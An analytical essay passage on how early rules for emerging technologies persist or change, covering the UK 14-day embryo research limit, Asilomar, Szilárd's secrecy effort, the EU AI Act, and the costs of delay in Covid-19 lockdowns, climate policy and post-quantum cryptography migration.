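Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that researchers have overlooked slow change and concentrated on long periods of stability and the sudden upheavals that end them. The British House of Lords, for example, began in the thirteenth century as a meeting of the king and powerful landowners. The Labour Party wanted to abolish it in 1900 but never did. Governments of different parties reduced its powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of those who had inherited their seats. By 2006 it had become a defender of civil liberties.

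Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of gradual change:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Markets gradually take over from state control in China |
| Layering | Legislators add new rules to the old ones | European governments add voluntary pensions to public ones |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but new conditions change their effect | Japanese voters move to cities, but politicians do not move parliamentary seats |
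| Conversion | People apply the old rules in a new way | American officials and courts turn a weak law on equal employment into a strong one |

Mahoney and Thelen argue that a rule lasts only if its supporters keep defending it and adapting it to new conditions. They expect layering or drift where opponents of reform can block a direct change. They think conversion is more likely where opponents can't block it and officials have some freedom in applying the rule.

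This criticism doesn't disprove Pierson's argument, since the House of Lords has survived for seven centuries. But anyone who claims that an early rule has lasted should say whether its wording or its effect has stayed the same.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The 14-day limit on human embryo research kept its wording while its effect changed. In 1978 British doctors delivered Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The government then asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for IVF and for research on human embryos. According to *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows, the committee weighed the usefulness of research against fears of "unscrupulous scientists" and claims that embryos deserved special legal protection. In 1984 it proposed allowing scientists to study an embryo in the laboratory for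 up to 14 days.

The 14-day limit falls just before the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body will form. Once the streak appears, an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this as the point at which an individual begins. A limit based on a stage of development would have been harder to enforce than a number of days. Warnock explained, in a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

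In February 1985, seven months after the report proposed the limit, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research altogether. The bill failed only because it ran out of time. Doctors and scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body, and supporters of research campaigned for five years. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research within the limit. That year's Act made it a crime to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license each project.

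### What the limit allowed and what it blocked

The limit probably helped make research politically acceptable, although the voluntary licences, the campaign and early successes in genetic testing also helped change MPs' minds. In the same year, Germany banned research harmful to embryos at any age, and its scientists still cannot do much of the work that British scientists can. British researchers have used embryos to develop tests for inherited diseases and a treatment that prevents mothers from passing on faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

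Parliament changed other parts of the law without changing the 14-day limit. In 2001 it extended the permitted purposes of research, which had mainly concerned reproduction and inherited disorders, to include other serious diseases. This allowed scientists to work on embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, Parliament layered new rules on the old one. Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls it remarkable that the limit has lasted for over three decades.

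For most of that time the limit did not restrict researchers, because they couldn't keep embryos alive for anywhere near 14 days. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew them for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. This is drift, since the law had not changed but now prevented work that scientists could do. It does not fit Mahoney and Thelen's scheme exactly, because they associate drift with rules that leave officials some discretion, and a 14-day limit leaves them none.

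Researchers are particularly interested in studying embryos between 14 and 28 days. After about 28 days they can study tissue that women donated after abortions, but they have very little from the two weeks before. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* describes hopes that such research could help reduce early miscarriages and detect or prevent heart defects and spina bifida. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports research on fertility and genetics, argues that the limit also discourages projects that would come close to 14 days, and that a longer limit would make better use of the embryos that patients donate.

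How much scientists would have learned without the limit on embryo research is uncertain, because nobody has done the research it prevents. Some of the expected treatments may never appear, and scientists may not be able to grow embryos normally for 28 days. But if Parliament waits until the benefit is certain, even prompt action will not undo the harm the delay has done to patients who would have benefited.

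### A guideline that changed faster than the law

Proposals to change the limit began as soon as it started to matter. In 2016 BioEdge was already reporting calls for a 21-day limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists and journals follow, relaxed its position. 444.hu's *Egy nemzetközi tudóscsoport új irányelveivel évtizedes akadály hárulhat el az őssejtkutatás elől* (2021) reports that countries could now use expert committees to judge individual proposals for research beyond the limit, provided the public broadly supported it. Robin Lovell-Badge, who led the group that wrote the new guidelines, said that scientists in England would still need a change in the law. Marcy Darnovsky, the head of a campaign group, objected that the new guidelines set no limit at all.

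The HFEA reached a similar conclusion more slowly. Its board considered the arguments in November 2024. Some opponents reject all embryo research, while others want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further. The HFEA decided that the case for extending the limit was stronger. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA's chief executive announced the proposal at a conference on the fortieth anniversary of Warnock's report.

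The HFEA can recommend a new limit, but only Parliament can change it. In the summer of 2026 the limit was still 14 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* describes a four-part review of the science, the ethics, public opinion and the options for reform, which the Council hopes will inform new legislation. In a briefing for a House of Lords debate that June, the Council pointed out that laboratories were destroying embryos at 14 days because of the law and no longer because of technical limits.

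Pierson's mechanisms explain only part of the delay. Extending the limit from 14 to 28 days would need little new equipment and hardly any retraining. Coordination matters somewhat more. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* notes that Britain would no longer match the United States, Japan, China and several European countries. But laboratories in different countries can work under different limits, whereas a train cannot run on track of the wrong gauge.

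The larger obstacle is probably political. Many people accepted embryo research because the law set a firm limit, and they may trust the next limit less if Parliament extends this one when it becomes inconvenient. The campaign group Right To Life UK opposes any extension of the limit. Scientists who want a 28-day limit must also ask Parliament to reopen a subject on which it once voted for a complete ban.

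The limit's precision has also left a gap, because scientists can now use stem cells to make structures that resemble embryos but probably fall outside the 1990 law's definition of one. In Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends additional legislation to distinguish these models from embryos and to stop anyone from placing a model in a womb or developing one that could feel pain.

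### Asilomar and the rules for recombinant DNA

American biologists also restricted their own research early, but loosened the restrictions within a few years. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium with genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could safely resume.

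The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for some of the work and banned a few experiments. Scientists then found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and years of work produced none of the feared diseases. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special approval.

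The restrictions delayed some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to use the human insulin gene had to work at Porton Down, a former biological warfare laboratory in England, because it couldn't find a secure enough laboratory in the United States. Genentech avoided this requirement by making the gene artificially, and was the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none of them. If it had passed one, the NIH could not have relaxed the rules on its own authority, and the statute might have lasted for decades, far longer than the delay of a few years that the restrictions caused.

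*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines whether Asilomar is a good model for people preparing for dangerous AI, comparing the two on points such as how new the danger was. People often cite the conference as a case in which scientists foresaw a danger and acted in time. MIRI, the AI safety institute that published the study, wanted to check whether that story was true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Grace interviewed two of the organisers, Berg and David Baltimore, among others.

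The story is right that scientists paused before anybody had suffered harm, but they weren't preparing decades ahead. Berg had planned an experiment of this kind in 1971, and other scientists had the basic technique by 1973. The participants knew which experiments worried them and could test the danger in the laboratory soon afterwards, whereas a government with a thirty-year forecast has neither advantage. The episode also doesn't show that the early rules prevented an accident, because later research suggests that most of the experiments would have been safe without them.

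Some of the thinking behind the rules outlasted the restrictions. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an account by an organiser of a later meeting, argues that much of the thinking after Asilomar equated safety with keeping organisms inside a laboratory. That approach is little help with a crop or a pollution-eating microbe that people intend to release. The 1976 guidelines banned deliberate releases. In 1983 the NIH approved a test by Californian scientists who wanted to spray altered bacteria on plants to protect them from frost, but legal challenges and further reviews delayed it until 1987.

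### Szilárd's attempt to keep fission secret

The physicist Leó Szilárd acted much further ahead of the danger he foresaw. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of technology, he had patented the nuclear chain reaction and anticipated its use in explosives by 1934. He offered the patent to the British War Office to keep secret, and the British military had accepted it by 1936. Grace's other case study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), concludes, in AI Impacts' summary, that the threat was fairly new and that people probably expected it to arrive abruptly. In these respects, Szilárd's case is a closer test than Asilomar of whether early action works against a distant danger.

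The patent hid Szilárd's own idea, but it could not stop others from making the same discovery. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Szilárd then asked physicists in several countries not to publish results that would show whether a chain reaction was possible. This voluntary rule had no means of enforcement and lasted about two months. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and by the end of April 1939 its measurements suggested that a chain reaction could work. By then German scientists had also told their government about the military possibilities.

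Secrecy worked better after war broke out in Europe. In 1940, American journals began sending sensitive papers to a committee that could hold them back. At Szilárd's urging, Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, whose project also had less money and political support than the American one.

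In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. The Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its own bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. Szilárd's early insight was useful, but neither his patent nor the later secrecy gave anyone a lasting lead.

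Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers six cases that resemble AI development, including the physicists of 1939 and Asilomar. It suggests that private groups are more likely to restrain themselves when the danger is obvious, the field is small, journals and respected scientists support the effort, and government might otherwise step in. This fits the difference between early 1939, when Szilárd had to persuade rival teams one by one, and 1940, when the journals cooperated. It also fits Asilomar, where the NIH could withhold funding from anyone who ignored its rules. Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most.

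### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a more recent attempt to regulate a technology early. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their purpose. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.

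This arrangement suited a program that marks exams much better than a general-purpose model, which can mark exams, write software and answer medical questions. The draft had no separate rules for such models. The member states and the European Parliament added some during negotiations, and the final Act, which took effect in August 2024, contains a chapter on them. Developers face extra duties if a model may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. People can check whether a model has passed this threshold, as they can with Warnock's 14-day limit. The Commission can also update the threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object, whereas the British regulator cannot change the 14-day limit itself.

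The high-risk duties proved harder to put into practice. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The amendment moved the duties for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

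The Act has therefore changed twice through layering, once before it became law and once afterwards, and legislators have also postponed its central duties before they applied. This is evidence that an early law on AI need not become rigid at once, but it is weaker evidence about the long run. Postponing a duty is easier than removing it, and the original division by purpose is still in place. Companies, consultants and national regulators will have more reason to defend that division once they have built their procedures around it.

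The postponement may also discourage preparation. A company that had paid to be ready by August 2026 got no legal benefit from that spending for another sixteen months, while a competitor that had waited could use the delay to comply more cheaply. If companies expect further delays, more of them may wait next time.

### Specificity, review and dependence

The four cases differ in how precise the early rule was, how people could revise it and who came to depend on it:

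| Early rule | How specific it was | How people could revise it | Who came to depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day limit | One number | Only by a new Act, with no fixed date for review | People who accepted research because of the limit, and countries that copied it |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Detailed lists of experiments and precautions | The NIH could revise them on expert advice | Mainly local communities that wanted reassurance |
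| Szilárd's secrecy | A general request about dangerous results | No agreed procedure | Almost nobody, while each team could gain by publishing |
| EU AI Act | Lists of uses and a threshold for large models | Regular reviews and some updates by the Commission, but a new law for larger changes | Regulators, companies and standards bodies, increasingly |

How specifically a rule was worded does not explain whether it lasted. The recombinant DNA guidelines were far more detailed than the 14-day limit, yet the NIH relaxed them in less than three years. Szilárd's request was vague, and it did not last either. Precise wording makes a rule easier to enforce, but it also makes it easier to see when the rule has stopped making sense, as the embryo researchers did in 2016.

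The power to revise a rule seems to matter more. After the same scientific advance in 2016, the stem cell society changed its guidelines in five years, while the British Parliament had not changed the law after ten. Politics could explain some of the difference, since the society answers to scientists and Parliament to voters. The NIH had a further advantage, because the scientists burdened by its rules were also producing the evidence on whether the rules were necessary.

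A review process is useful only if somebody has the knowledge to carry it out. The NIH set up its expert committee in 1974, before it had any guidelines to revise. In the first section's terms, the committee was early preparation, and it made the guidelines, which were an early commitment, easier to correct. Such preparation partly answers the Collingridge dilemma, as long as the harm from a mistaken rule appears quickly and the experts are not too close to the people they regulate.

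However, an early rule can win support partly because it is hard to revise. If the HFEA could have extended the 14-day limit by itself, MPs who distrusted scientists would have had less reason to vote for research in 1990. A treaty makes a promise even firmer, as the Outer Space Treaty does for the use of space. A government could therefore put the few promises that public consent depends on into law, require legislators to vote on them again on a set date, and leave technical details such as thresholds and safety levels to a body that can revise them.

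## The cost of acting late in epidemics, climate policy and cryptography

A government that waits avoids writing a bad early rule, but the delay may cause other harm. Researchers have tried to measure that harm for epidemics, climate change and the encryption that protects internet traffic. Each estimate depends partly on a model of what earlier action would have achieved, because that action never happened.

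### One week in March 2020

At the start of an epidemic, each infected person usually infects several others, so infections grow exponentially. If they double every three days, they grow in a week by a factor of:

2^(7/3) ≈ 5

A government therefore faces five times as many infections if it acts one week late and 25 times as many if it acts two weeks late. In the first section's formula, k is about 0.23 a day, whereas the lead of the French spinning districts grew by only 0.023 a year.

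Infections in Britain were doubling about this quickly in early March 2020. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, later concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites modelling in which an earlier lockdown leads to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Hallett's statement on the *Module 2 Report* puts the reduction at 48 per cent.

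Delay also left the government with fewer choices. By the time ministers first considered a lockdown, they could no longer avoid one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's press release *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* suggests that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

### The model behind the 23,000 deaths

The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* dates the modelling to 2021. The figure matches a study published that year by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They fitted a model of how the virus spread in care homes and the wider community to English data on tests, hospital patients and deaths, then reran it with the lockdown a week earlier. First-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), so the earlier lockdown might have prevented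 between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

Even the central estimate is smaller than the doubling rule implies. If a week's delay had multiplied infections by five, locking down a week earlier should have prevented about 80 per cent of the deaths. A 48 per cent reduction corresponds to infections doubling every seven and a half days. The most likely reason is that growth had already slowed in the week before the lockdown, as people followed the advice of 16 March or stayed at home on their own initiative.

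Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the epidemic may have slowed even more than that. He worked backwards from daily deaths, using the usual time between infection and death, and concluded that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began. But Knock and colleagues found that only the lockdown consistently brought the epidemic under control. It is hard to use deaths to date the peak in infections to within a few days, because some patients die within two weeks of infection and others after six. If Wood is right, the lockdown deserves less credit. The delay could still have done harm, though, since people could also have started avoiding each other a week earlier.

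The calculation also covers only the period up to 1 July 2020. By the time the pandemic officially ended in 2023, it had killed 227,000 people in the United Kingdom, and the BBC notes that the Inquiry does not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced this total. Some people who avoided infection in the spring because of an earlier lockdown would have caught the virus in the winter. But part of the benefit should have lasted, because treatment improved and vaccination began in December. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00 to 0.79 per cent. Even if every infection had only been postponed until treatment was better, about a fifth of the deaths would not have happened.

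### How work on MERS sped up the vaccines

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans assumed influenza. Some American scientists had prepared for a coronavirus. Coronaviruses cause both Covid-19 and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which doctors first identified in 2012.

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a spike protein that changes shape during entry. The most useful antibodies recognise the spike's shape before entry, but spikes made in the laboratory tend to flip into the later shape. In 2017 a team that included Barney Graham, Kizzmekia Corbett and Jason McLellan reported that it had held the MERS spike in its first shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is stiffer. McLellan and Graham had solved a similar problem in another respiratory virus four years earlier.

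After Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the American team could make the same two changes at the matching places in the virus's spike protein. The NIH and Moderna settled the design of their vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, the day Britain introduced its advisory restrictions. Pfizer and BioNTech also used the two changes in their vaccine.

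Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, almost eleven months after the sequence appeared. Most of that time went on steps that the MERS work could not shorten. Researchers had to give the vaccine or a placebo to tens of thousands of people, leave several weeks between doses and wait until enough of them had caught the virus. Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases, of which 162 were in the placebo group. Governments saved time by paying companies to manufacture doses before anybody knew whether they worked, which risked money but not safety.

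It is also difficult to say how much time the two proline changes saved, because the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine used an unmodified spike and still protected people. Its designers had prepared differently, by testing a MERS vaccine that used the same harmless carrier virus. Both teams had a method they could adapt to a new coronavirus, and this may have mattered more than any one design feature.

A government can also act too early. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine influenza, and President Ford soon announced a plan to vaccinate the entire American population. About 45 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Roughly 450 of those vaccinated developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme in December. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government and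 criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. In the first section's terms, making the vaccine was preparation, and the government could have stored it until the disease began to spread.

### Carbon lock-in and the case for delay

Climate change moves far more slowly than an epidemic, so economists have disagreed about whether to hurry. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial countries had become locked into fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions had grown up together, a condition he called carbon lock-in. The petrol car, for example, depends on refineries, filling stations, mechanics' training, fuel taxes, and suburbs that people can reach only by road. Each part makes the others more useful, and some people have reasons to defend it. Unruh thought this could keep low-carbon technologies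 from spreading even when they were better value.

In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that existing fossil-fuel equipment alone would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if owners used it as they had in the past. Planned power plants raised the figure to 850 billion. The world could emit only about 510 billion tonnes in total and still have an even chance of keeping warming near 1.5°C.

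In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds made the best-known case for cutting emissions later. They argued in *Nature* that the world could reach the same final concentration of carbon dioxide by many routes, and that the cheaper routes began with modest cuts and steepened later. Power stations last for decades, so replacing them as they wear out costs less than scrapping them early. New technologies would make later cuts cheaper, and money invested elsewhere in the meantime would grow. At 5 per cent interest, $23 set aside today would cover a $100 expense in thirty years. Oceans and forests also have more time to absorb carbon dioxide that is emitted early, so the world can emit slightly more overall.

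Even the cheaper route that Wigley and his colleagues describe requires action, because it works only if somebody develops the new technologies and companies stop building long-lived equipment that they will later have to abandon.

### The reply from inertia and learning

Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade replied in *Nature* the following year. Their model added the extra cost of making the same emissions cut quickly rather than slowly, and the uncertainty about how low the concentration of carbon dioxide will have to be. With both included, they found that earlier cuts are worth paying for as insurance.

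Suppose that a country has 100 coal-fired power stations of evenly spread ages. Each lasts 40 years, and the country must close all of them within 40 years. If it builds no more, the last one will wear out just in time. If it keeps replacing old coal plants with new ones for a while, some of the new ones will have to close early:

| Years before the country stops building coal plants | Plants that close early | Average working life lost | Total lost |
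|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 5 years | 125 plant-years |
| 20 | 50 | 10 years | 500 plant-years |
| 30 | 75 | 15 years | 1,125 plant-years |

Doubling the delay quadruples the waste, because more plants close early and each loses more of its life. Wigley and his colleagues said the long life of power stations is a reason not to scrap existing ones, but because of this waste it is also a reason not to build more. They could reply that the losses come in 40 years' time, and that discounting at 5 per cent reduces them to a seventh.

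Discounting is a weaker defence of delay when the target is uncertain. If the country learns in year 20 that it must finish by year 30, it will lose 1,125 plant-years if it is still building coal plants, but only 125 if it stopped building them at the start. If climate change instead proves milder than expected, the country that stopped early will have paid for expensive alternatives it did not need. Option value can therefore favour stopping early as well as waiting, because coal plants and the carbon dioxide they emit are both hard to undo.

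The two sides also disagreed about why technology gets cheaper. If solar panels get cheaper simply as time passes, waiting saves money. Grubb argued that they get cheaper largely because companies make and sell them, in which case a country that waits for cheap panels relies on others to buy the expensive ones. The history of solar power since then supports Grubb. Prices fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, after Germany and other countries had subsidised early buyers, though research and cheap manufacturing in China also contributed.

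### Why inventors stay with the older technology

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and their colleagues, shows how delay can raise costs even without long-lived equipment. It models an economy that can produce with a clean technology or a dirty one. Scientists earn more by improving the more advanced technology because it has the larger market, so if the dirty technology starts ahead, its lead keeps growing.

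Suppose that the dirty technology is 20 per cent more productive than the clean one, and that whichever one the scientists work on improves by 2 per cent a year. If a government moves them all to the clean technology now, that technology will catch up in about nine years. If the government waits ten years, the gap will grow to 46 per cent and catching up will take another nineteen years, so the clean technology will catch up twenty years later than if the government had acted now.

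Once the clean technology is ahead, scientists choose to work on it without encouragement. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that a temporary carbon tax and research subsidy can be enough, as long as clean and dirty products are close substitutes. The timing of these policies matters as much as their size, as with subsidies in Arthur's model. Economists including Hourcade, who had also replied to Wigley, objected that assuming close substitutes made the change look too easy. Solar electricity, for example, cannot fully replace electricity from a gas plant unless it can be stored overnight.

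Aghion and another group of colleagues looked for this kind of path dependence in the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They used patents from firms in 80 countries, separating "dirty" patents on petrol and diesel engines from "clean" ones on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars. The more a firm had patented in either category, the more it went on to patent in that category. Inventors also tended to follow the work of other firms near them. The pattern fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity.

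Fuel prices could shift this pattern. Each firm sold cars in a different mix of countries, so a fuel tax increase in one country affected some firms more than others. Firms facing higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. This comparison is stronger evidence than the fact that clean firms stay clean, since a firm with a green-minded founder would do so anyway. But patent counts measure progress only roughly, because a patent may describe a minor improvement or an idea that nobody uses.

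Later sales suggest that the industry's lock-in was partial. The International Energy Agency reports that more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrid. Carmakers benefited from large subsidies in China and from batteries that other companies had first improved for telephones and laptops. The mix of cars on the road is changing more slowly, because a petrol car sold in 2024 may still be running in 2040.

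### Mosca's inequality

Delay is harmful in cryptography because an attacker can record an encrypted message now and read it later. Most secure internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact. It also provides digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. In the usual version, RSA-2048, the large number has up to 617 digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*).

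In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently find the primes behind an RSA key. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Nobody has built one large enough to break RSA. Cryptographers have designed replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist such a machine, and the remaining question is when to switch to them.

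Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced this question to an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which a message must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the old codes, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break them. Some secrets will come out too soon if:

x + y > z

If secrets must last 10 years, replacing the current codes takes 8, and a machine that can break them is 15 years away, the first two periods together exceed the third by 3 years. Messages sent in the first five years are safe because their secrets expire before the machine arrives. The new codes protect messages sent from year 8 onward. Messages sent in the three years between are exposed, and each year's delay in starting the replacement exposes another year of messages.

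By the same inequality, the organisation could wait seven years before starting if the machine were 25 years away. If it were five years away, the attacker could read even messages sent up to five years ago. New encryption cannot protect those messages, so under the earlier threshold for preparation they are a loss that no crash programme can avert.

For most signatures, x is close to zero, because somebody who forges a signature in 2040 cannot use it to change a payment that a bank completed in 2030. But signatures are harder to replace. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, find that organisations can already replace key exchange at little cost, whereas signatures and small devices with slow radio links remain difficult.

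### How large a machine an attacker would need

The value of z is the hardest to estimate. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* puts mainstream estimates at five to twenty years. Engineers can estimate the size of the machine needed more precisely, and that size has been falling.

Qubits make frequent errors, so a useful quantum computer has to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025) reduced the estimate to under one million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, using the same assumptions about the hardware.

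Gidney attributes the reduction mainly to three changes. His method does the arithmetic approximately, which takes fewer logical qubits. It also stores idle information more densely and sets aside less space for preparing the special quantum states that the calculation uses up. His design has 1,280 mostly idle logical qubits, each made from 430 physical qubits, and 131 active ones that need 1,352 each. Space for the calculations takes another 170,352 physical qubits, for a total of 897,864. One run lasts about 12 hours, and finding the primes takes about nine runs. Allowing for errors, that comes to five days, which Gidney rounds up to a week.

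The estimated size therefore shrank by a factor of 20 in six years, or by half every 17 months. Extending this trend would be wrong, because Gidney writes that he sees no way to cut the size by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware.

Other researchers have since made different assumptions. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, studied elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much web traffic with shorter keys than RSA. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, considered machines that hold single atoms in place with lasers and can move them around, which allows a more compact kind of error correction. The French company Alice & Bob proposed "cat qubits", which are designed to make one of the two main kinds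 of error very rare. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* describes its results, which other scientists have not yet reviewed. The main estimates are:

| Date | Code | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
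| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | About 10 days |
| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3 days |

The smallest estimates depend on the most optimistic assumptions about hardware. The company Alice & Bob assumes that a cat qubit can go 100 years without the rarer kind of error, but the longest average it has measured is 44 minutes. If the interval were an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Cain and colleagues assume that the atoms complete each round of error checks in a thousandth of a second, several times faster than in a recent experiment.

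Existing quantum computers are far smaller than an attacker would need. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists processors with 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and experiments with up to about a hundred logical ones. It also cites a 2022 estimate that breaking an elliptic-curve code within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. The gap has narrowed mainly because of better mathematics, which gives defenders less warning than the construction of a large machine would.

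Babbush and colleagues withheld the design of their attack and instead released a proof that lets others check the attack's size without learning how it works. Żarski and colleagues report that another group published a design needing similar resources three months later, in June 2026. The secrecy had lasted about as long as Szilárd's agreement among physicists in 1939. A public contest then produced further improvements by the end of July, partly with the help of AI.

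### Standards, deadlines and broken candidates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a public competition for post-quantum cryptographic algorithms in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM replaces current methods of exchanging keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA replace current digital signatures. In March 2025 NIST chose another method for exchanging keys, HQC, which uses different mathematics from ML-KEM and could serve as a backup.

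The competition showed why early commitment would have been risky. One candidate, SIKE, survived until 2022, when two researchers in Belgium broke it in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* HAWK, a signature scheme in a second competition, had passed two rounds of examination before its designers withdrew it in July 2026 because other cryptographers had found a serious weakness. An organisation that had adopted either scheme early would have had to switch again, and with SIKE its messages would have been less safe than before.

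Engineers have two ways to reduce this risk. They can design "crypto-agile" systems, in which an operator can change the cryptographic algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. Collingridge recommended this kind of correctable decision. They can also use an old algorithm and a new one together, so that an attacker must break both. NIST compares this to putting two padlocks on a door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*.

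After the standards were finished, governments brought their deadlines forward. In 2022 the United States aimed to replace as much of its vulnerable cryptography as feasible by 2035. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, requires federal agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) describes NIST's final timetable, published in October. NIST will "deprecate" the old public-key codes after 2030, meaning that organisations may use them at their own risk, and forbid them under its standards after 2035.

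Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly wants organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, upgrade the most important by 2031 and finish by 2035. The European Union expects critical infrastructure to switch by 2030, according to Techzine.

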